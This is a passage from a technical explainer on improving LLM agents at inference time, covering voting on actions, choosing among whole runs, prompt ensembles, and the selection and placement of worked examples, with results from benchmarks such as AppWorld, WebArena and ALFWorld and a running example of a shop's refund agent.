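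Scoring also ignores agreement among samples, which is what makes voting useful. The proposal the model gave the highest probability wins even if few other samples agree with it, so a high-probability mistake can beat several sound alternatives. In the refund example, the tool call might well score highest because its format leaves little choice of tokens, while a message can continue in many ways at every word.

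For models whose APIs return only text, Wang, Prasad and colleagues used smaller open models to score the outputs. Scoring GPT-4's outputs this way raised its success on WebShop by four points over voting. When they asked CodeLlama to state its confidence in words and used that as the score, CodeLlama reached only 27.6% on Bash, below the ordinary vote.

For a tool call, a program can often solve the matching problem more simply. It can put the arguments in a fixed order, convert "£38.00" and "38" to the same number, and then compare the tool names and arguments. The order number, amount and recipient of a refund must match exactly, but the free-text reason needn't.

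Looser measures of similarity are risky for voting on actions. *CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for organising groups of agents, compares pieces of code by the types of element they contain, such as function calls and numbers. This measure would count a call that refunds £38 and one that refunds £380 as identical, because both contain the same types of element. It may still be adequate for grouping programs before a discussion.

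### Voting on every step of a web agent

A model can group proposed actions by meaning before counting votes. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) used this method for a web-browsing agent that ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step, the agent sampled $N$ actions, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. A model then grouped equivalent actions, and the agent carried out the one with the most votes.

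| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite: success | WebArena-Lite: tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Online-Mind2Web: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks of typically 8 to 12 steps, five votes raised the score by 3.6 points but used nearly five times the tokens, and further votes added almost nothing. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites and averages 17 steps, every increase in the number of votes made the agent worse. The Online-Mind2Web results come from a single run per task, and another model judged success, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline is steady enough to take seriously.

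Lee and colleagues think the votes probably split across actions that meant the same thing but looked different. If so, their grouping model missed many matches. Voting itself may also have hurt. An agent that keeps clicking a dead link may eventually choose a different action by chance, but a vote of 20 would suppress that choice every time.

They then replaced the count with an arbiter, another call to the same model, which receives the page and the grouped proposals and picks one. With five proposals per step, this raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4%, and on WebArena-Lite from 42.4% to 42.8%. A vote among ten arbiters gave 30.7% and 44.6%, but 20 arbiters did worse than ten on both. A more elaborate method that refined the proposals over several rounds made as many as 80 calls per step and did no better than the simpler ones.

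The arbiter helped most when the proposals disagreed. When they nearly all agreed, it sometimes overruled a correct choice. Lee and colleagues therefore call it only when the vote is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the margin, which is the leading action's share of the votes minus the runner-up's, and by the entropy, $-\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is the share of votes for action $a$. The entropy is the sensitivity measure of Errica and colleagues without the division by $\ln C$. A vote of four to one has an entropy of 0.50 and a margin of 0.6, so the agent might follow the majority. A split of two, two and one has an entropy of 1.05 and a margin of zero, which would be a good reason to call the arbiter. This selective method improved on majority voting by up to 11.8% and used fewer tokens than applying the same amount of sampling and selection everywhere.

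Votes in failed runs had higher entropy and smaller margins than those in successful runs, and the difference grew at later steps. A shop could use the same signal to decide when to pass a case to a person, though it would miss unanimous mistakes.

It is doubtful that the proposers should discuss their choices before voting. Ma and colleagues found that, on school arithmetic problems, agents shown other agents' answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Those agents were answering questions rather than taking actions, but the result is a reason to collect votes separately.

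### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result for voting on steps comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six discs but failed almost completely as the number grew.

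Their system makes a fresh model call for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Nothing else from earlier steps enters the context, so old reasoning can't interfere with the current step.

The system samples answers for each move until one is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the chance that the right one wins is

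$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

and the chance of completing $s$ steps is $P_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$.

This rule uses calls more efficiently than a fixed majority. In the 100-step example with a 1% error rate, requiring a lead of two gives a 99% chance of success with about 204 calls. A majority of three that stops once two votes agree gives a 97% chance with about 202 calls. When the first two votes disagree, the majority rule decides on the third vote, while requiring a lead of two means sampling until one side is two ahead.

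The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two gives a 35% chance of completing the million-step puzzle, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rates of several models on a sample of steps and chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small, fairly cheap model, with $k = 3$. The system made every move correctly, using at least three calls per move and more than three million in all.

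It also discarded answers as suspect before counting votes if they exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. The error rate rose sharply beyond about 700 tokens, from about one in 1,000 to roughly 10%. Such long answers were rare, so removing them barely changed the average error rate. Discarding suspect answers helped more by reducing shared errors. When a program tried to repair badly formatted answers so that they could count, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than expected if errors were independent. Discarding those answers instead reduced the number of such moves.

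Some moves remained unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. A preliminary test had given only weak evidence that errors were independent. No move went wrong in both of two passes over 10,000 sampled moves, but at an error rate of one in 1,000, each pass would contain about ten errors. Even if a tenth of these were shared on average, the two passes would have no errors in common about a third of the time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the prompt to break up shared errors, which would turn the vote into a prompt ensemble, but they didn't test this.

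Breaking the task into single moves kept the cost down. If each call instead produced a block of $m$ moves, two votes would match only if the whole blocks matched, and the expected cost would grow in proportion to $1/p^{m-1}$. With blocks of 100 moves, that factor is 2.7 at a 1% error rate per move and about 34,000 at a 10% error rate. This is also why nobody takes an exact-match vote over entire trajectories.

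The puzzle suits this method better than most tasks do. The researchers supplied a strategy that gave one correct next move for every position, and each call needed only a short description of the current state. A short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan rather than devise one. They report promising early experiments in which agents also propose and vote on ways to divide up a multiplication problem.

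A refund agent can't rely on these conditions, because the customer may say something unexpected and her reply determines the number and type of steps. Voting also requires the right action to be more likely than any wrong one at every step, as in Condorcet's theorem. Suppose the model performs 19 of 20 steps perfectly but has a 40% chance of reading the 30-day rule correctly in the remaining step. Requiring a lead of three votes at that step lowers the whole task's success rate from 40% to 23%.

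### Choosing among whole runs

When an agent researches a question and reports an answer, running it several times is fairly safe, because reading documents changes nothing. Voting on the answers is then easy, but it ignores how each run reached its answer. *TRACE* (2026) tests a small selector that picks one of the existing answers and also uses the evidence each run gathered, including which documents the runs share. With 16 runs by gpt-oss-120b on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, majority voting scored 66.0% and the selector 74.3%, its largest gain on long research tasks. On a collection of shorter question sets, the selector beat majority voting by 2.6 points.

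Majority voting can't pick an answer when every run gives a different one. If a user asks which companies care about a certain topic and why, each run may return a different list, with several correct items and some gaps. *KARL* (2026) describes a case in which a further run read the candidate answers and wrote a better one than any of them. The new answer included a correct point that only 40% of the runs had found, which a majority vote on each point would have dropped. The paper offers this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often merging also keeps an error that only one run made.

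Choosing among runs that operate a computer is harder, because each run may contain dozens of screenshots, most of them irrelevant. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) first turn each run into a short account of what it changed. For every action, a model compares the screen before and after and records the effect, with a close-up of the area around the pointer. This can reveal, for instance, that a click on "Save" did nothing, although the agent continued as if it had worked. A second model then compares the accounts and chooses one run.

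They tested this on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux computer, with ten runs per task.

| Model | Average single run | Best of ten, chosen by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |

Comparing the runs directly mattered. When a model instead scored each GPT-5 Mini run separately from 1 to 5 and the highest-scoring run won, success was 50.4%, hardly better than a single run. With five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5, success reached 72.6%. The paper describes this as surpassing human performance, which is listed as 72.36% on the benchmark, but the difference is less than one task.

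Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that choosing at each step can commit an agent to a difficult route when an easier one exists. This is plausible, and their system scored 69.9%, compared with 63.4% for a rival that selects among GPT-5's proposals at every step. But the two systems use different agent software. With an older model, o3, a single run of their agent scored 61.1%, while the rival scored 53.1% even with step-by-step selection. Much of the gap may therefore be unrelated to whether the choice is made at each step.

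The improvement requires many more model calls. With GPT-5, one run took about 35 calls and 15 minutes, so ten runs take about 350 calls, plus the calls to describe and compare them. The runs took place in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of a computer where mistakes do no harm. Following common practice, the test left out eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks because they needed Google Drive credentials that the sandbox didn't have. Many of the tasks a business would give an agent also depend on outside accounts.

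### Rewording a robot's instructions

The problem with repeated runs is especially clear with robots, since a robot that knocks over a bottle can't try again from the same position. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use prompt ensembling in a way that avoids this problem. Their models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the wine bottle on the rack", and output movements as tokens. They use the average probability of the chosen tokens to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task.

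Before the robot moved, the researchers gave the model 20 rewordings of the instruction and averaged its confidence estimates. The robot then followed only the original instruction, and the software discarded the movements the model generated for the rewordings. The ensemble could therefore improve the estimate of success but could not affect whether the robot succeeded.

For OpenVLA, the model that benefited most, the average gap between confidence and success rate changed as follows on three sets of 500 simulated trials:

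| Set of tasks | Success rate | Gap, original instruction | Gap, average of 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.116 |

Three other models improved much less or, by this measure, not at all. Even for OpenVLA, the average squared gap between confidence and the result of each trial fell by only about 3% to 4%. That gap also depends on how well the confidence estimates separate successes from failures, so the ensemble mostly corrected the general level of confidence and was little better at identifying the trials that would fail. The ensemble would be of limited help to a team that wanted the robot to stop before a particular accident.

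The discarded movements also show that an exact-match vote would have worked badly. The first movement under a rewording matched the original in all six motion coordinates only 10% to 43% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Most of the differences were small, and the commands to open or close the gripper nearly always matched. Averaging the movements would not require a match, but it could be dangerous. If one wording sends the arm to the left of a glass and another sends it to the right, the averaged movement may hit the glass.

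### One agent or several for the same budget

Some of the benefit of several runs may come from the extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one model call with several multi-agent designs under equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. In one design, an ensemble, several workers shared the token limit and answered independently, and a judge chose among their answers. The scores below are average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

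| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Splitting a small budget left each worker too few tokens to reason well. With 10,000 tokens the difference almost disappeared, because the single agent had stopped improving. A debate between two agents did better than the ensemble at most limits, but it still beat the single agent on average only at 100 tokens, where no design could reason usefully. A multi-agent design that worked through the question in stages also overtook the single agent when the researchers replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones.

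These were text questions that required a model to combine several facts. The agents took no actions, and Tran and Kiela state that their study didn't cover tools. Their theoretical argument is that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context they came from. That holds when one agent already has all the information. Separate runs that search different websites or try different menus can each find something new, so the argument doesn't show whether an acting agent should use its budget for one run or several.

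Tran and Kiela's token limit excludes the prompt, but Lee and colleagues found that prompts made up the vast majority of their web agent's tokens, since every call has to process the page again. With five proposals for one action, the model processes the same page five times. A fair test for an agent would have to count those tokens too, and use tasks where the agents take actions.

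## Choosing and placing worked examples

When every proposal contains the same mistake, such as counting the 30 days from the order date, voting can't correct it, but a worked example may. To use examples well, a developer collects successful runs, checks them with a program and selects the ones relevant to each new task. The developer then decides how much of each run to show and where to put it, and tests the resulting prompt on tasks outside the collection.

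*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these choices on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending a friend a payment request with a particular note. The agent writes Python snippets that can call any of 457 functions across nine simulated apps, including email, shopping and payments. Programs then check that the agent made every change the task required and no others. The main test has 168 tasks, in 56 scenarios with three variants each.

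### Collecting and checking runs

Few teams have trajectories of solved tasks, and writing them by hand is slow. Gupta and colleagues had the agent produce its own. It attempted each of 147 training tasks, and a checker decided whether it had succeeded. They added each successful trajectory to a collection, and the agent then retried the unsolved tasks with the most similar solved task in its prompt. After several rounds, the collection covered 141 of the 147 tasks.

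A shop could do the same with old refund requests that its staff have decided. The agent would work in a copy of the shop's system with a simulated customer, and a program would compare the final database with the staff's decision. The program should also check that the customer agreed before the agent issued the refund. Someone should still read a sample of the runs that pass, because an agent may recover from a poor decision and succeed, and later runs may copy that decision.

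The agent's own trajectories seem to work at least as well as human-written ones as examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 50.6% of the AppWorld test tasks with one fixed human-written trajectory, and 58.9% with a trajectory picked at random from the agent's collection. The comparison used only one human-written trajectory, which may not have been especially good.

### Choosing by similarity or as a set

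The simplest way to choose examples is to rank the stored tasks by their similarity to the new one. A small model called an encoder turns each task description into a vector (a list of numbers), and a program compares the vectors. Gupta and colleagues also tried a finer comparison, BERTScore-Recall (BSR), which gives every token its own vector. If the new task has tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and a stored task $z$ has tokens $z_1, \ldots, z_m$,

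$$\text{BSR}(x, z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j} \; x_i \cdot z_j$$

One way to choose worked examples finds the best match in a stored task for each token of the new task, then averages the match scores. A stored task scores highly if it covers everything in the new task, even if it also contains other things.

Ranking can waste space when the prompt has room for several examples, because the top two may be nearly the same. Set selection scores the examples together. For a set $Z$ of stored tasks,

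$$\text{Set-BSR}(x, Z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z \in Z} \max_{j} \; x_i \cdot z_j$$

so a token needs a good match in only one of the examples. A program builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the score most.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a cracked kettle and also wants another order sent to her new address. The table gives invented scores for how well three stored examples match each part of her message. (The real method compares tokens, but the principle is the same.)

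| Stored example | Damaged item | Refund | New address | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund for a cracked teapot | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B: refund for a chipped mug | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| C: change of delivery address | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

Ranking picks A and B, so the agent sees two refund examples but none of a change of address. Set selection also starts with A, but then adds C, because C raises the set's score from 0.70 to 0.95 while B would leave it at 0.70. If there is room for only one example, both methods pick A.

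Both methods compare task descriptions, which may not mention what makes a case difficult. Two messages about a cracked kettle may match closely even though one customer wrote on day 5 and the other on day 31. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The stored tasks come with solutions but the new task doesn't, so the selection can't compare the steps each one needs.

### Results on AppWorld

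The main results are for GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024.

| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed | Tasks completed in repeated runs | Scenarios with all three variants completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One, fixed and human-written | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One, random | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| One, most similar vector | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
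| Two, random | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
| Two, ranked by BSR | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Two, selected as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Including a relevant example helps a lot, but selecting two examples as a set improves on ranking them by so little that the difference could be chance. A gain of 0.9 percentage points is one or two tasks out of 168, and a gain of 3.6 points is two scenarios out of 56. A developer could start with plain ranking and switch to set selection if customers often ask for several things at once.

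Replacing one random example with the most similar one raised average completion by 5.1 points and success across repeated runs by 13.6 points. If the random example changed from run to run, some of the larger gain came from the changing prompt rather than from relevance.

The published percentages also show how the improvement came about. A completion rate of 65.8% would be 110.5 tasks out of 168, so the figures appear to be averages over two runs. On that reading, the tasks divide as follows:

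| Examples in the prompt | Succeeded twice | Succeeded once | Failed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 44 | 87 |
| One, fixed | 68 | 34 | 66 |
| Two, selected as a set | 103 | 15 | 50 |

Without examples, the agent passed one run and failed the other on about a quarter of the tasks. With two selected examples, that share fell to 9%, and the number of tasks it failed in both runs fell by 37, to 50. This is better than voting could achieve, but more runs would probably have solved few of the remaining 50.

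Even with the best selection, the agent failed at least one variant in 46% of the scenarios. It completed all three variants in the other 54%, but would have done so in only about 28% if failures had been independent, so failures evidently cluster in certain scenarios. A shop's agent with the same pattern would handle most kinds of request well and repeatedly fail at a few, which are the obvious candidates for new examples or for passing to a person.

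Some of the benefit may come from information about the tools. An AppWorld agent normally spends steps looking up how each function works before calling it. The example trajectories contain the results of earlier lookups, and the prompt tells the agent it needn't repeat them. This probably explains part of the fall from 21.9 steps to 11.5. An agent whose prompt already describes all its tools, like the refund agent, may gain less.

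### Whole trajectories or short snippets

Gupta and colleagues put whole trajectories near the start of the prompt, after the general instructions and before the new task. They present the trajectories as examples and state in a later guideline that the email addresses, access tokens and variables in them are no longer valid. The refund prompt needs a similar warning about order numbers and amounts, since the agent could otherwise refund the teapot in the example.

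Every model call includes the whole prompt, so a long example is expensive. Each additional trajectory added about 100,000 tokens per task, which implies a trajectory of roughly 8,000 tokens repeated over about 12 steps. Using two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost of a task by 40%. With two trajectories selected as a set, the agent completed only about three more tasks out of 168 than with one ranked by vector similarity, but it completed all three variants in five more scenarios. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on how much the shop loses when it treats similar customers differently.

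Providers' discounts for recently processed text can apply to a selected trajectory from the second call of a run. If the trajectory is fixed, the discounts can also apply across customers.

Showing short snippets when the agent needs them uses fewer tokens. After each step, a program searches the stored trajectories for thoughts similar to the agent's latest one. It adds up to two matches to the end of the prompt, each with its action, its result and the step that followed. The snippets stay for one step, and then the program looks for new ones. In the refund case, the thought "I need to check whether she is within the time limit" could bring up an earlier check that counted from the delivery date. The agent would see it just before making the same check, whatever the customer's first message said.

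Snippets cost very little and generally improved performance, though less than whole trajectories did. Gupta and colleagues recommend including as many trajectories as possible and then adding a few snippets, but their GPT-4o results only weakly support adding the snippets. When the prompt already had two trajectories selected as a set, adding snippets left completion at 65.8% on the main test and lowered it from 38.7% to 38.2% on a harder one. Snippets look more useful as a substitute for trajectories a team can't afford.

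They also tried dividing each task into subtasks, with examples for each one. The examples were much shorter, but the agent performed worse than when it worked through the whole task in one go. They suspect that planning the subtasks before seeing any data led to inaccurate plans.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and replaces trajectories with short written tips. A model extracts the tips from past runs, including some on recovering from errors, and the system adds the five most relevant ones to the prompt. A tip such as "count the 30 days from delivery" takes a dozen tokens, but it is an instruction, so it may leave out details that an example would show.

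### Letting the collection grow

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied an agent that keeps adding its own successful runs to the collection. They started with 4 to 18 human-written examples per benchmark and had GPT-4o mini attempt a long series of training tasks. At each decision, the agent saw the 6 or 10 most similar examples. They left out failed runs because someone would have to work out which steps had caused the failure before the agent could learn from them.

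They compared this simple method with two ways of improving the collection. The first grows five collections in parallel and, each time they double in size, replaces the one with the worst recent results with a copy of the best. The second scores individual trajectories. If trajectory $\tau$ appeared in the prompt $f_i(\tau)$ times during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed, the trajectory's score is

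$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i \, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

For example, a trajectory that appeared six times during a successful task and twice during a failed one scores 0.75. For each training task, the method keeps only the successful trajectory with the highest score.

| Collection | ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | InterCode-SQL (database queries) | Wordcraft (combining elements) |
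|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Plus the agent's own successes | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| With the best collections copied | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| With the best trajectories kept | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| With both methods | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Just saving successful trajectories produced most of the improvement on ALFWorld and more than half of it on InterCode-SQL and Wordcraft. On ALFWorld, it helped as much as replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with the human-written examples. The score $Q$ should help remove runs that succeeded despite bad decisions, but it measures only association. A good trajectory that the system retrieves mainly for difficult tasks will score badly. Comparing trajectories for the same training task limits this problem, because the system will tend to retrieve these trajectories in similar situations.

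Reaching 89% on ALFWorld took 3,500 training tasks, far more than many teams have. With 100 tasks, the simple method still reached 84%, while the two refinements together reached 81%, probably because there was too little data to tell good examples from bad. A shop with a few hundred old refund cases should probably just save the successes.

Five runs of the simple method on the same tasks produced noticeably different success rates. Early successes influence which later tasks the agent solves and how, so small differences at the start grow. Developers should therefore test the exact collection of examples they will deploy, then add nothing to it until the next test. If the collection keeps growing while in use, customers can also influence later runs.

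The collection can also help predict failures. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the task and the first observation, how likely the agent was to succeed. Given one task the agent completed and one it failed, the classifier gave the completed task the higher probability 77% of the time on InterCode-SQL and 71% on Wordcraft. That is too weak to rely on alone, but it could help a shop decide which requests a person should check.

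### Examples from a stronger model

A cheap model can use trajectories from an expensive one. Gupta and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-4o mini trajectories from GPT-4o. With two selected trajectories plus snippets, its task completion rate was 14.3 percentage points higher than with the fixed example, and it took 40% fewer steps.

In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the idea again with somewhat newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved the training tasks, and GPT-4.1 mini then received relevant parts of Claude's trajectories at each step. On the same 168 AppWorld tasks, the smaller model's success rate rose from 28% without examples to 55% with them. With examples, it cost an average of $0.089 per task, compared with $0.589 for Claude. On ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 18% to 87%, close to Claude's 89%. The gain on AppWorld is similar to the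 one Gupta and colleagues found, which suggests that their result wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o.

One system combined examples with a form of voting. At each step, GPT-4.1 mini proposed three actions. If all three agreed, the agent carried out that action; otherwise, Claude chose the action. On ALFWorld, the system reached 96%, better than Claude alone, and cost $0.024 per task compared with Claude's $0.059. Claude received no examples when it took over a step, so its own score might also have risen with them. On AppWorld, where another model judged whether differently written code was equivalent, the system achieved 79% of Claude's accuracy at less than a third of the cost.

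These costs don't include producing the examples. On ALFWorld, that required running 500 tasks at Claude's full price, which came to $29.50. The savings would cover this after 843 tasks. A shop that handles 20 refunds a month would take more than three years to break even.

### Examples of single tool calls

An example can also be a single call to a tool. Developers normally describe a tool to a model with a schema, a formal list of its inputs and their types. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) points out that a schema shows which calls are valid but not how people use the tool. In its example, a tool for creating support tickets requires only a title. The schema allows a due date but doesn't give its format or show when to include a customer's contact details.

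Anthropic puts sample calls in the tool's definition. One sample reports a critical login failure and includes contact details, a due date and instructions for alerting a manager. Another requests a new feature and gives only a title, labels and the name and ID of the person asking. A third contains just a title. Together, they show the date format and suggest that urgent problems need more detail.

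In Anthropic's internal tests, worked examples of tool use raised accuracy on complex inputs from 72% to 90%. The company doesn't name the models or give the number of tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the method is easy to try. Anthropic recommends one to five examples per tool, with realistic data and varying levels of detail, and only where the schema leaves the correct use unclear. According to its documentation, clear tool descriptions matter most.

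A refund tool might record amounts in pence, so that £38 is 3800. A schema that requires only a whole number would also accept 38, and the customer would get 38p. One sample call would show the convention, and the tool's description should state it too.

### Mixing the formats of examples

Examples can also make a prompt less sensitive to its format. *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles* (Ngweta, Kate and colleagues, 2025) describes Mixture of Formats, a method that gives each of five examples a different layout, with different labels and punctuation. The prompt also includes an instruction to rewrite each example in another format. The idea comes from computer vision, where training on pictures in many styles makes a model less likely to link the style to the answer.

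They tested the method on 16 text datasets with four models, using ten formats of the ordinary prompt and ten of the mixed one. The spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats usually stayed the same or fell. For the strongest model, Llama 3 70B, they list the best and worst accuracies on six datasets, where the average spread fell from about 15 percentage points to 7. On one dataset, the worst format's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 46.4%, while the best format's hardly changed. The method increased the spread in a few cases, and the researchers don't know why.

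Unlike a prompt ensemble, this method needs only one call per question, though the rewriting makes the output longer. The experiment introduced the mixed layouts and the rewriting together, so it doesn't show which one helped. It also didn't compare the method with an ensemble or test it on agents. An agent's tool calls have to follow one exact format or the software can't carry them out, so a developer trying mixed formats should vary only the parts that the model reads, such as the layout of the customer's message or the order record.

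### Tasks unlike the examples

The last step is to test the agent on tasks unlike any in the collection. AppWorld has a second test for this, with 417 harder tasks that involve apps missing from the training tasks. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it was given one fixed example and when it was given two selected as a set.

| Test | Measure | One fixed example | Two selected examples | Gain |
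|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Tasks completed | 50.6% | 65.8% | 15.2 points |
| Main test | All three variants completed | 30.4% | 53.6% | 23.2 points |
| Unseen apps | Tasks completed | 33.6% | 38.7% | 5.1 points |
| Unseen apps | All three variants completed | 18.0% | 24.8% | 6.8 points |

Selecting examples helped about a third as much on the harder test. A trajectory from a music app can't show how an unfamiliar app's functions work. A shop should expect a similar drop in benefit when it adds a new type of request, such as warranty claims, and should test old and new types separately so that good results on one don't hide poor results on the other.

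In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation, based on models' internal representations, for why examples from other apps help. They named the points of a grid after fruits and gave models the list of fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. A few pairs of fruits then illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps right", and the model had to apply it to another fruit. To answer, the model had to work out the grid's layout from the walk and then use it. Models did poorly when given only this task, but improved when the prompt first showed solved cases from grids with different arrangements of fruit, even though they could not copy the answer from those cases.

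The researchers then looked at the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers which fruits were neighbours. The probe worked about equally well with and without examples, so the examples hadn't improved the model's map of the grid. But a probe trained without examples worked less well when examples were present, because the examples had changed where in the hidden states the map was.

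The model also relied more on the map. When the researchers erased the map from the hidden states, the probability of the correct answer fell, and it fell further when the prompt contained examples. To check that the drop came from losing the map, they compared it with the effect of erasing the same amount of unrelated information. The examples also shifted the model's attention from the instruction to the random walk.

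If the same thing happens in agents, an example could help a model use information already in its context, even when the example concerns a different app. The study gives some support for this, since adding examples from other websites improved models' choice of actions on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks. But the researchers examined the hidden states only on the grid puzzle, in fairly small models, and they say greater use of the map is only one of several reasons for the improvement.

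Newer agents often fail to use available information. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 30 AppWorld runs in which GPT-5 mini had failed. In 11, the agent acted before obtaining information it needed. In one of these, it had to delete a payment card from every app but removed it from only one and never checked the others. In another 10, its action contradicted information it had already received. A worked example can show an agent checking every app, but it can't supply the contents of a particular customer's accounts.

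Their method, ACCORD, adds a second agent that steps in before any action that changes data. This agent searches earlier observations for relevant facts, makes further read-only checks, and blocks the action if it conflicts with the evidence. Together with a short instruction to explore before acting, this raised GPT-5 mini's completion rate on the tasks with unseen apps from 42.0% to 62.6%. That gain of 20.6 points is much larger than the 5.1 points that selected examples added for GPT-4o on the same tasks, although the models and baselines differ. For unfamiliar requests, a shop may therefore gain more from checking each refund against the live record than from adding another old case to the prompt.

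## How worked examples mislead an agent

On AppWorld, worked examples helped less when the new task involved an unfamiliar app. In other tests, the model performed worse with them than with different examples or none. This usually happens because the model follows a feature of the examples that the developer didn't intend as guidance, such as the type of task, the most common outcome or the exact order of steps.

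### Examples of the wrong task

The clearest evidence comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores with six types of task: putting away one object, putting away two, cleaning, heating, cooling and examining. Yao and colleagues gave their agent two worked examples, always of the same type as the new task. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati questioned that choice in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024). Their fuller version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (2025), kept the game and the new tasks the same and changed only the examples. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

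| Model | Both examples match | One of two matches | Neither matches | Six examples, one of each type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | Prompt too long |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60.0% | 6.6% | 50.0% |

When neither example matched, every model fell to single digits, although the six task types share up to 80% of their actions. The paper also reports a significant drop when only one of the two examples matched, but these results show a clear drop only for GPT-3.5 Instruct. The two GPT-4 versions each completed four fewer tasks out of 60, and Claude 3 Opus completed two more. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 46.6% to 28.3%, but with a different prompt that put all of an example's thoughts at the start of the example.

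Part of the collapse may have happened simply because the examples didn't show the agent how to do its task. Besides the examples, the standard prompt contained little more than an instruction to solve a household task. In the test with two wrong examples, an agent that had to heat something saw only examples of putting objects away.

An agent can also fail when the examples show every command it needs. When GPT-3.5 Instruct had to put away two objects and the examples showed one, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. When it had to put away one object and the examples showed heating, which involves the same steps and more, the rate fell from 18% to zero. Each figure probably comes from only about 20 tasks, but both drops suggest that the model was following the plan in the examples instead of the new instruction.

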